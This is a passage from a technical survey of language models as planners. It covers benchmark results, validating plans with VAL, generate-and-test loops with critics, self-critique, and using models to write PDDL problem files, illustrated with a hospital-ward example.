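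A count of solved tasks also leaves out the hardware, money and time each method needs. The planners run on an ordinary processor, while frontier models need data-centre hardware. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview cost about 42 dollars per 100 tasks and averaged 40 seconds per small Blocksworld task. Fast Downward took 0.12 seconds on a personal computer and cost practically nothing. Where a correct domain file exists and a planner can handle it, the planner is usually the better choice. A language model is more useful on tasks that planners fail to solve, and it is safe to try one there because the validator rejects invalid plans.

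### What remains of the claim that language models cannot plan

Several studies from 2026 still report poor planning, but mostly for smaller or older models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tried to separate the effect of a task's structural difficulty, measured by the length of its shortest plan, from the effect of its names. They replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless strings. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks with ordinary names, 47.5 per cent with half the names replaced and 40 per cent with all of them replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same, so the names must account for the drop, though its size is uncertain with so few tasks. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions when names were replaced.

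Debnath and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that raised the scores of o1 and its successors. They also tried three smaller open models, and none of the four solved a single Logistics task. In that test, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better on disguised Blocksworld tasks than on ordinary ones, which they could not explain. They lacked the resources to test frontier models and say their findings do not extend to those models. Yet in their introduction they put the success rate of frontier models below 3 per cent, citing a 2023 paper.

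Other researchers test the component skills of planning. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel et al. (2026) found that nearly all the models they tested scored below 65 per cent on questions such as which actions are possible in a given state. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. To find out how many separate abilities the scores reflected, they fitted statistical models from educational testing to each language model's 1,040 answers. Two abilities explained the pattern best, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning were better at working out which actions are possible and what they change, but hardly better at telling which facts can never become true or which must be true at some point in every plan.

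These questions about reachability concern all possible plans, whereas producing a plan requires finding only one. A model can therefore be good at planning but poor at judging whether a task is possible, which would fit o1's difficulty with impossible tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test much larger models, so it is unclear whether the weakness persists in them.

Long plans are another recurring problem. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) simplified Sokoban so that the number of moves was the main difficulty, and found that reasoning models became steadily less reliable once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Monti et al. suspect that small errors in tracking the state accumulate and that the model cannot recover from them. Frontier models found longer plans in the larger benchmark, so 25 moves is not a general limit.

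The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date as a description of the best models' success rates, though it is still roughly right for many small models. It remains true that no language model is guaranteed to produce a correct plan. In *Planning in the LLM Era* (May 2026), Katz, Kokel and colleagues called asking a model for a plan in one go inherently unsound and incomplete, and they prefer to have models write planners instead. This criticism would apply even to a model that had solved all 360 tasks, because it could still fail on the next one. Whether the frontier models reason or retrieve is still unknown.

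### Why validate when most plans pass

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 tasks, nearly a third. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, but a language model often returns something that looks like a plan, and without a validator the overseer cannot tell it from a valid plan.

A benchmark score may not carry over to other tasks. o1-preview did far worse on larger Blocksworld tasks than on small ones, although the rules and actions were the same. Long plans are especially risky, because even a tiny chance of error at each step adds up over a thousand actions.

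A robot that starts on an unchecked plan may get stuck halfway. In the hospital ward, that could leave a patient in the corridor with no clean bed. Goebel and Zips measured what percentage of the planned actions were possible when the plans were carried out. The best model, o1, reached 73.4 per cent, while Llama 405B reached only 13.9 per cent.

People cannot reliably replace a validator. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4's suggestions to 48 people who were solving Blocksworld tasks. Three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their plan. These numbers are small, but the tasks had at most five blocks, and few people would read a thousand-action plan as carefully. Asking the model to check its own work is no safer, at least with smaller models. When Huang and colleagues asked their open models whether candidate answers were valid, the models were right only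 half the time.

A validator would have rejected every plan that o1-preview wrote for impossible tasks. But it cannot catch the error when a model wrongly reports that a solvable task has no solution. Goebel and Zips saw o1 make this error too, on competition tasks with ordinary names. An overseer should treat a report that a task has no solution as a failed attempt unless it comes with a certificate of unsolvability.

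## Returning errors to the model in a generate-and-test loop

A validator that rejects a plan also reports what went wrong, and a program can add that report to the next prompt. Researchers call this back-prompting. It turns a single request into a generate-and-test loop:

```
prompt := domain file + problem file + instructions
repeat up to k times:
    plan := the model's answer to the prompt
    errors := everything the critics object to in the plan
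    if there are no errors: return the plan
    prompt := prompt + plan + errors
return "no plan found"
```

A critic is any component that accepts a plan or reports what is wrong with it. In the simplest loop, VAL is the only critic. For Ann's task in the hospital ward, a model might first propose transferring her to bed B and then cleaning bed A. VAL would report that the transfer requires bed B to be clean. If the model then adds `(clean bed-b)` to the start of the plan, the plan is valid and the loop ends in its second round.

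### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati and colleagues generalized the loop into the LLM-Modulo framework in the same 2024 paper that argued language models cannot plan. The framework replaces the single validator with several critics, each of which checks one kind of requirement. Hard critics check whether a plan is correct, for example whether every precondition holds and the plan stays within its time and resource limits. Soft critics check style and preferences, such as whether the people affected would find the plan easy to follow. The loop returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it. A language model may serve as a soft critic, because the plan's correctness does not depend on the soft critics.

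A controller merges the critics' reports into one prompt. It can also reword the prompt to push the language model towards a different kind of plan. The language model proposes plans, converts them into the formats the critics read, and helps users fill gaps in a vague request. It can also help an expert write the domain model.

People take part only when an expert approves the domain model, once per domain, and when a user clarifies the request, once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the rounds of correction because these would take too much of their time. They also cite the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Similarly, a person who keeps hinting at what is wrong with a plan may end up doing the planning for the model.

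They concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than the loop on tasks it can handle. They favor the loop because critics are easier to combine than planners. A planner needs every requirement written in a language it supports, whereas each critic only has to judge a finished plan in its own terms. They compare this to mission planning at NASA, where each specialist confirms that they have no objection to a plan.

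### Why soundness and completeness have different sources

As with a single validator, soundness comes from the checking, not the model. If each hard critic rejects every plan that breaks its requirement, any plan the loop returns will meet all the requirements the critics check, but it may break requirements that have no critic.

The loop can return only plans that the model proposes, so its completeness depends on the model. If each try independently has probability *p* of producing a valid plan, the probability that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This approaches zero as *k* grows if *p* is above zero, but if *p* is zero, every try fails. Feedback is useful if it raises *p* from one round to the next.

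### The first experiment with VAL

In a 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues took 150 tasks that GPT-4 had failed in a single try, 50 from each of three domains, and returned VAL's errors to the model for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld tasks, in 3.68 rounds on average, and 35 of the 50 Logistics tasks, in 3.31 rounds. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are misleading, it solved only 5, in 7 rounds on average.

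Kambhampati and colleagues later summarised the first result as an improvement in Blocksworld performance to 82 per cent, but that figure covers only tasks that GPT-4 had already failed. GPT-4 solved about 34 per cent of all the tasks on the first try, so repairing 82 per cent of the rest would bring the total to about 88 per cent. A second experiment supports this estimate. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 random Blocksworld tasks in a single try and 88 with VAL's feedback.

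The same estimate for Mystery Blocksworld is only about 14 per cent. VAL's reports were just as accurate there, but GPT-4 could make little use of them. Every plan that passed was still valid, so the disguised names reduced completeness but did not affect soundness.

### Whether the content of the feedback matters

A feedback loop gives the model more tries as well as more information. To separate these effects, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared several kinds of loop in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, again with GPT-4. They used 100 tasks from each of four domains: the two versions of Blocksworld, graph colouring (where linked points must have different colours) and the Game of 24 (where the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24). The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds, and each prompt contained all the earlier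 attempts and the criticism of them. In another kind of loop, GPT-4 received only the original prompt, repeatedly, until a correct checker accepted an answer.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Correct checker, yes or no only | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
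| Correct checker, first error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct checker, all errors | 83% | 6% | 34% | not tested |
| 15 fresh tries | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 25 fresh tries | 72% | 14% | 44% | 42% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 42% | 4% | 14% | 6% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters very little, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This conclusion fits the results in three of the four domains. In graph colouring, for example, the three kinds of feedback from the correct checker scored between 34 and 38 per cent, and 15 fresh tries did slightly better.

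In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 per cent, too large a difference to attribute to chance on 100 tasks. First-error feedback also solved 19 more tasks than the same number of fresh tries. Much of the improvement over a single try still came from having more guesses, since fresh tries gained 28 percentage points and first-error feedback gained 47. The size of the feedback effect is uncertain because the 2023 self-critique study found a smaller one, with 37 of 50 tasks solved using yes-or-no feedback and 43 of 50 using first-error feedback.

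Blocksworld may differ because GPT-4 could use the error reports. If the error is that a block is not clear, the model can move whatever is on top of it. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same report uses a misleading name for the fact, and the model has to infer from the domain file which action would make it true.

The fresh tries also show that failures cluster on particular tasks. If GPT-4 had a 40 per cent chance of success on every try at every task, the chance of failing 15 independent tries would be 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05 per cent. It would have solved more than 99.9 per cent of the tasks, but it solved 68 per cent. GPT-4 must therefore have been likely to succeed on some tasks and very unlikely to succeed on others. A task with a 4.5 per cent chance of success per try has about a 50 per cent chance of being solved within 15 tries, so most of the 32 unsolved tasks were probably harder than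 that for GPT-4, and ten more tries solved only four of them.

### The model as its own critic

In the table, having the model check its own plans instead of using a validator improved on a single try only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, often because it relied on links that were not in the graph. The loop then discarded good answers and ended on worse ones.

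GPT-4 was a better checker in Blocksworld, but still unreliable. Stechly and colleagues had it judge 500 plans, and it accepted 18.55 per cent of the invalid ones and rejected 15.48 per cent of the valid ones. (These rates imply an accuracy of 82 per cent, but the paper gives 71.8, so the rates may be only approximate.) If 40 per cent of 1,000 plans were valid, as in the single-try test, GPT-4 would accept about 338 of the 400 valid plans and 111 of the 600 invalid ones, so about a quarter of the plans it accepted would be wrong.

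Repeating the check makes this worse, because every invalid plan is another chance for the checker to accept one wrongly. If the model cannot solve a task and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 15 invalid plans, ending the loop, is 1 − 0.8145¹⁵, or about 95 per cent. Results were similar in the 2023 self-critique study, where 38 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 accepted in the loop were invalid, and only 7 of the 45 tasks without a valid final plan ended without its approval.

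*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, reported much better results. It used models from October 2024 and allowed them up to ten rounds. On the 600 small Blocksworld tasks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent, or to 89.3 per cent when each verdict was the majority of five checks. With a validator's feedback, the score was 91.5 per cent. In Logistics, self-critique raised the score from 60.7 to 93.2 per cent, close to the 95.0 per cent with a validator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also gained more than 20 points each on Blocksworld, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve there.

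The instructions to the critic made much of the difference. The prompt contained the domain file and numbered instructions to look up each action's preconditions, check them, apply the action and write out the resulting state. On tasks with up to seven blocks, critique with this prompt raised the score from about 56 to 79.5 per cent. The score was 74.4 per cent without the domain file, and 64.0 per cent without either the file or the numbered instructions. With only a general request to verify the plan by reasoning about it, the score was 57.5 per cent, hardly more than with no critique. Better instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step as a checker, it wrongly accepted only 7.6 per cent of invalid Blocksworld plans, but the loop still solved just 53 per cent of the tasks.

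Gemini was in effect carrying out a validator's algorithm in prose. Bohnet and colleagues argue that most planning tasks of interest have no perfect checker, which is a good reason to study self-critique. But their prompt contained the domain file that VAL needs, so anyone able to use this prompt could run VAL instead.

Although the scores are similar, an overseer is less likely to learn of a failure with self-critique than with VAL. With VAL in the loop, Gemini failed on 8.5 per cent of the Blocksworld tasks, and VAL identified every failure. With self-critique, Gemini failed on 10.7 per cent, and its most common mistake was to accept an invalid plan, which the overseer would then receive without a warning.

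### Reasoning models and checks in mid-thought

Reasoning models already criticise their plans while they think. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined how well three open reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, do this on 500 tasks from five domains. Whenever a model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", their program paused it and asked it to write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far. VAL checked that plan, and the model then continued as if it had not been interrupted.

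The models were poor at detecting their own mistakes. When the plan so far contained an impossible action, the models had changed the plan's existing actions by the next check in only 32 to 37 per cent of cases. They also abandoned valid plans. The largest model failed 32 of the 100 tasks in Miconic, the lift domain, and in 27 of those it had reached a valid plan before settling on an invalid one.

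External feedback helped with both problems. The largest model solved 82.8 per cent of the tasks in a single try and 92.6 per cent when VAL returned errors on its finished answers for up to three rounds. Xu and colleagues also used VAL to check plans during the reasoning. If the plan so far was valid, the program stopped the model and returned that plan. If an action was impossible, the program inserted VAL's report, and if the same error persisted over three checks, it asked the model to rethink the whole plan. Combining these checks with feedback on finished answers solved 98.4 per cent of the tasks and used fewer tokens than feedback on finished answers alone. The smallest model improved only from 10.4 to 19.6 per cent, since feedback cannot make up for a model that rarely comes close to a valid plan. The planner Fast Downward solved all 500 tasks.

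Stechly and colleagues' finding that self-critique usually makes results worse therefore no longer holds as a general rule. It was based on GPT-4, and results from several models from late 2024 already contradicted it. A correct validator still gave higher scores in nearly every comparison. But Bohnet and colleagues used models that predate the current reasoning models, and Xu and colleagues used small ones, so neither study shows how reliably a frontier model of 2026 can check its own plans.

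### Critics written as code

Many planning requests come without a domain file, including those in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests. One is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of 1,400 dollars. The model receives lists of flights, restaurants and accommodation and must produce an itinerary. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) built a loop for this task with critics written as ordinary code. One critic checked the format, some checked hard constraints such as the budget and room type, and others checked common-sense requirements such as not eating at the same restaurant every day. Over 180 requests, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4 to 20.6 per cent within ten rounds.

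The older GPT-3.5 Turbo solved none of the requests in a single try and 5 per cent with all the critics. It solved 2.8 per cent with only the common-sense critics and 1.6 per cent with only the hard critics. A loop that lacks some critics also stops too early, because it returns the first plan that satisfies the rest.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to three kinds of scheduling: planning a trip through several cities with limited flights, arranging to meet as many friends as possible in one day, and finding a meeting time that fits several people's calendars. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one try and after up to ten rounds.

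| Task | GPT-4o, single try | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single try | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Large tasks remained difficult even with the loop. On 200 trips through ten cities, GPT-4o solved none in a single try and 6 with the loop, while Claude solved 8 in a single try and 15 with the loop.

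The critics were the benchmarks' own marking code, so the loop could check plans against that code up to ten times, while the single try could not use it at all. This is a fair test of a system whose users have such code, but it does not show that the model became better at planning.

Gundawar and colleagues write that every plan the system returns is guaranteed correct, but the guarantee depends on the code that checks the plans. In the friends task, the only critic besides the format check looked for conflicts of time and place. A plan to meet one friend when five were available would pass, although the task was to meet as many as possible. The calendar benchmark, by contrast, could reject correct answers because it recognised only one solution per task, even when there were several. Gundawar and colleagues had to correct the code.

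Language models can also write the critics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics for TravelPlanner from a description of the data and of what to check. After small repairs to syntax and function calls, they matched the existing critics. The researchers could confirm this because they already had correct critics. Without those, a user has to read the code or test it on known good and bad plans.

### Corrections that stay in the prompt

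An ordinary loop discards its corrections when a task ends, so the model may repeat the same mistake on the next one. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, collect corrections on training tasks and keep them in the prompt permanently. The model writes its plan as a series of small steps with named inputs and outputs, such as listing the actions possible in a state. A checker finds the first impossible action, and a simulator or planner supplies the correct output for that step. The step's input and correct output become a short example in the prompt. For Ann's ward, the example could record that when Ann is in bed A and bed B is free but dirty, the only possible action is `(clean bed-b)`.

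DeepSeek V3 had to find paths between two rooms on an 8 × 8 grid. After 60 training tasks, with about 2,000 characters of corrections in the prompt, 89 per cent of its paths reached the goal without crossing a wall. With the same prompt format and no corrections, 33 per cent did. When the prompt instead contained 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar tasks, the model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Complete solutions mostly show steps the model can already do, whereas each correction addresses a step it got wrong.

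Kumar and Cohen prefer to return the first error because an impossible action leaves the next state undefined, so later errors may only be consequences of it. In mazes, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 57 per cent of tasks with first-error corrections, 56 per cent with corrections of all errors, 46 per cent with corrections of the last error, and 51 per cent with correct examples from randomly chosen steps. When the prompt contained no drawing of the maze, the success rate fell to 8 per cent with the random examples but only to 30 per cent with first-error corrections.

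The corrections do not have to be perfect. Success fell from 55 to 35 per cent when the researchers corrupted half of them at random, and was also 35 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of the simulator, wrote the corrections.

Such corrections mainly teach the model which actions are possible, not which ones lead to the goal. In Sokoban with one box, 46 per cent of DeepSeek's plans contained no impossible action, but only 20 per cent reached the goal. Kumar and Cohen present their method's not needing a checker after training as an advantage. Omitting the checker saves time but removes the guarantee that the plans are valid, so an overseer should still validate them.

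### Choosing the feedback, the number of tries and when to stop

The best default is to return the first error together with the facts that were missing. This worked as well as a full list of errors in Blocksworld, and Gundawar and colleagues found the same in calendar scheduling with GPT-4o mini, while yes-or-no feedback was consistently worse. Including earlier failed plans also helped, but including more than about ten added little. Each round also takes more compute as the history grows, since the prompt contains fourteen failed plans by the fifteenth round. In domains with unfamiliar names, where GPT-4 could not use the feedback, fresh tries take less compute and may work just as well.

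Changing the prompt can improve results more than criticising the plan. When Gundawar and colleagues edited the lists in the prompt to remove accommodation that a critic had ruled out, GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner rose from 21 to 36 per cent. Asking GPT-4o mini for several schedules at once raised its calendar-scheduling score after ten rounds from 62 to 87 per cent, though part of that gain comes from giving the critics more plans to test.

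The right number of tries depends on the chance of success per try. To solve a task with 95 per cent probability, a model needs 6 independent tries if each has a 40 per cent chance of success, 59 if each has a 5 per cent chance and 299 if each has a 1 per cent chance. Because failures are concentrated in certain tasks, most tasks still unsolved after the first few rounds are difficult ones. GPT-4's successful repairs took between three and four rounds on average in Blocksworld and Logistics, so a limit of 10 to 15 rounds is reasonable for a similar model. A stronger model may need fewer rounds on the same tasks.

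More tries also make it more likely that a critic will accept an invalid plan. If a critic wrongly accepted one invalid plan in a thousand, at random, it would let at least one through in about 1.5 per cent of loops with 15 invalid plans, but in about 63 per cent of loops with a thousand. Real bugs are not random, and detailed error reports could lead a model to them. It is therefore worth re-examining the critics before allowing more tries.

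The loop should stop as soon as every hard critic accepts a plan and return that plan unchanged, because further reasoning can spoil it. If the same error keeps coming back, starting over is likely to be more useful than reporting the error again. If the budget runs out, the program should return "no plan found" rather than the last attempt, which the critics rejected.

If there is a domain file, the program can then pass the rejected plan to a planner. Valmeekam and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of GPT-4 with LPG, a planner that can repair a flawed plan. In Blocksworld, LPG averaged 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans and 15.8 when starting from nothing. The repaired plans were all valid but longer, averaging 10.8 actions instead of 8.5.

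## Having the model write the problem and a planner solve it

In most of the experiments so far, someone had already written the problem file. On a hospital ward, a request is more likely to arrive in ordinary language. If the ward has a domain file that its staff trust, a language model can write the problem file from the request and a planner can search for a plan. Researchers call a language model in this role a formaliser.

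### From a request to a plan

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which a language model translates a task description into a problem file, a planner finds a plan, and the model translates the plan back into prose. A human expert provides the domain file. The prompt also contains one worked example, a simple task description from the same domain with its problem file.

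Suppose a nurse writes, "Ann is in bed A, which is clean. Bed B is empty but still dirty. Please move her to B and get A ready for the next patient." The model has to write `(is-free bed-b)` for "empty" and leave out `(is-clean bed-b)`, because PDDL treats unlisted facts as false. It also has to add `(is-clean bed-a)` to the goal, because getting bed A ready means cleaning it. The planner then returns the same three-action plan as before, and the model puts it into words for the nurse. No validator checks this last translation, so a program with a fixed sentence for each action would be safer.

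Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline, LLM+P, with GPT-4 on 20 tasks from each of seven domains. When GPT-4 planned directly, with a worked example in the prompt, it solved 30 per cent of the tasks in Blocksworld and 50 per cent in Grippers, a version of Gripper with several robots. LLM+P solved 90 per cent in Blocksworld and 100 per cent in Grippers. It solved none in Floortile, a domain about painting floors, where GPT-4's problem files left tiles unconnected and so made tasks unsolvable. Without the worked example, LLM+P failed on every task. In one problem file written without the example, GPT-4 used a predicate that the domain did not have and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

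### Parsing, solving and meaning the right thing

A problem file can fail in three ways, and papers often report only the first two. It may not parse, for instance because a bracket is missing. It may parse but have no solution, as when the ward's file omits `(is-free bed-b)`. Or it may have a solution but describe a different task from the one requested. The model might leave `(is-clean bed-a)` out of the goal, or add `(is-clean bed-b)` to the initial state. VAL cannot detect either error, because it checks the plan against the file the model wrote.

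*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures how often problem files written by language models parse, have a solution and describe the right task. The benchmark pairs 145,918 problem files from the Blocksworld, Floor Tile and Gripper domains with descriptions in English. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent parsed and 94.4 per cent had a solution, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task. The best model in the study, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained on such pairs, described the right task in 34.2 per cent of its files.

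To count a file as correct, they had to decide whether it was equivalent to a reference file, which may use other names or list other facts. Two problem files for the same domain are equivalent if some one-to-one matching of their objects makes both the initial states and the sets of goal states identical. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It turns each initial state and each goal into a graph, with a node for every object and every listed fact. Edges connect each fact to its objects and record the predicate and the order of the arguments.
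2. It completes each goal by adding every fact that is true in all the goal states reachable from the start.
3. It joins each initial state to its completed goal and looks for a matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

The second step matters because people can write the same goal in several ways. The nurse's goal contains two facts, that Ann is in bed B and that bed A is clean. In the only reachable state where both are true, bed A is free and bed B is clean, so a goal that lists all four facts is equivalent. If the goal lists only Ann's new bed, completion adds that bed A is free and bed B is clean, but not that bed A is clean, so the algorithm treats this as a different task. For requests such as "build a tower of three blocks", where any blocks will do, the algorithm compares the initial states and the goals separately.

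Zuo and colleagues proved that the algorithm accepts a pair of files exactly when they are equivalent. It takes about 12 milliseconds per pair, but completing the goal requires separate code for each domain. It also needs a reference file, which nobody has for a new request. Dantas and colleagues point out that this makes the problem circular, because checking the meaning of a formal description requires another formal description that is already correct.

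The figure of 24.8 per cent overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood a task. Many errors came from adding object types to domains that did not use them, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types. The figure is also out of date. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six were correct more than 92 per cent of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent. But these models wrote only goals, not initial states. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording, which a stronger model cannot always resolve without asking the tester.

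### Natural descriptions and added constraints

Benchmark descriptions often follow PDDL almost word for word, which makes them easier to translate than a description written by a nurse. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) compared three styles of description for the same kind of task. The models had to write the domain file as well as the problem file, which is harder than the task in LLM+P. The table shows how many of 100 Blocksworld tasks ended in a valid plan, checked against reference files that the models never saw.

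| Model and method | Close to PDDL | Partly templated | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formaliser | 89 | 67 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, direct planning | 29 | 35 | 33 |
| o3-mini, formaliser | 94 | 70 | 68 |
| o3-mini, direct planning | 96 | 87 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, formaliser | 84 | 75 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct planning | 86 | 85 | 91 |

Formalising helped GPT-4o a lot, but the two reasoning models did better when they planned directly. In Logistics, o3-mini's score as a formaliser fell from 47 to 7 as the descriptions became more natural. Natural descriptions leave out facts that people take for granted, such as that nothing lies on the top block of a stack. A formaliser has to write these facts down, or the planner will treat them as false.

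A trusted domain file would prevent only some of these failures. Huang and Zhang examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on natural Blocksworld descriptions. The problem file had errors in 18 of them, and the domain file in only 2. In Logistics, nearly all the failures they examined had errors in both files.

A year later, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added a one-sentence constraint to each description, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. The models again wrote both files. The constraint often halved the scores of both formalisers and direct planners, and even Gemini 3 Flash's score fell by around 30 per cent. Direct planning scored higher overall, with or without constraints. Without constraints, formalisers did better on 50-block tasks and with disguised names, but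 they lost this advantage when constraints were added. PDDL3 has a notation for constraints, but it gave worse results than ordinary PDDL because the models made more syntax errors in it.

When the domain file is fixed, the model cannot express some constraints in the problem file. It can add a fact about the start or the goal, but "clean the old bed immediately after every transfer" would require a change to the actions. If the model drops the sentence, the planner still returns a plan, and nothing warns the nurse that it leaves out part of her request. A formaliser therefore needs a way to report what it could not express.

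### Repairing the problem file

A program can return error messages from parsers and planners to the model, just as it returns VAL's reports on a plan. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, compared such repair with training. They built NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 solvable tasks from 13 domains, with descriptions generated from templates. They trained small models on correct problem files and also trained them to prefer these to damaged versions. During testing, a program asked the model for minimal corrections over up to five rounds. For the files that parsed, the table shows how many the planner could solve.

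| Model | Before training | After training | Training and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Training produced nearly all of the improvement for the first three models. It made GPT-OSS worse, and repair only returned that model to its starting level. Since 84.9 per cent of Llama's final files parsed, the planner found a plan for about 69 per cent of all its tasks. But Jiang and colleagues report that 81.2 per cent of its tasks led to a plan similar to the reference plan. The two figures cannot both be true under their definitions, so they are best read as approximate.

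This kind of repair aims for a file that the planner can solve, but such a file may not be accurate. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery task in which the model left out a road between two places. Adding the road is right if it exists, but the same feedback could lead a model to invent a free bed when the ward has none. When the planner finds no plan, the program should tell the model to compare the file with the request again, and allow it to report that the request is impossible.

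*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) added a check on meaning that works without a reference file. Its loop accepts a problem file only if the file parses, fits the domain file, has a plan that VAL accepts, and passes a language model's comparison with the description. Acceptance and agreement with the reference files could still differ substantially, including in runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because in most of the domains the researchers could compare only the listed facts, so a goal with one extra, implied fact counted as a mismatch.

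### Building the file through tool calls

Another approach is to catch errors before they enter the file. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste connected models to Unified Planning, a Python library for describing and solving planning tasks. The model calls tools, rather than writing PDDL, to declare an object, an initial fact or a goal, or to undo an earlier declaration. The library keeps the current version of the problem, rejects declarations that don't fit the domain, and shows the model the updated problem after each change. When the model asks for a solution, it must first compare the problem with the original request once more.

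They tested two open models on 2,550 tasks from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, and compared every finished problem with a reference file.

| Model | Errors with tool calls | Errors when writing PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.24% | 7.06% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.59% | 5.53% |

Errors became more common in larger tasks when the models wrote PDDL, but not when they used the tools. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 tool calls, and 43 per cent of the rejected calls would have made the problem inaccurate. The final comparison with the request turned a wrong problem into a correct one in only 2.7 per cent of runs.

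The structured format and the immediate checks probably helped more than working in small steps. One of the tools declares a whole problem at once, and runs that used it were correct in 1,590 of 1,598 cases. The models that wrote PDDL also had no such checks before the planner ran. The descriptions came from templates, so the low error rates may not hold for descriptions in a nurse's own words. In the ward, the library would reject `(is-clean ann)` because Ann is not a bed, but it would accept `(is-clean bed-b)` even if nobody had cleaned bed B.

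### Choosing between formalising and direct planning

When a language model writes a plan directly, the plan may contain impossible actions or miss the goal, and a validator with a correct problem file catches these errors. A sound planner avoids them, but it will solve the wrong problem if the model misreads the request when writing the problem file. Direct planning is no safer when the request arrives in prose, because someone still has to write a problem file before the validator VAL can check the plan. Researchers can validate such plans only because they have kept a reference problem file.

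Planners have a clear advantage where the length or cost of a plan matters. Liu and colleagues asked a robot to put a bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4's own plan took the bottle to the pantry first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner's route passed the can on the way and cost 22, the lowest possible. But guaranteeing the best plan can take too long. Within 200 seconds, an optimal planner solved 20 per cent of the tasks in Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain, while LAMA, which accepts longer plans, solved all of them.

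Formalising should also take less computation, since the model leaves the search to the planner, but reasoning models often search anyway. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models on scheduling, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. In 85 per cent of cases, the model worked on the solution while it was supposed to be formalising, and this took up 24 per cent of all reasoning tokens. The program usually computed the answer again, but 9 per cent of programs copied at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, along with any errors in it. Nineteen programs simply printed a wrong answer from the reasoning.

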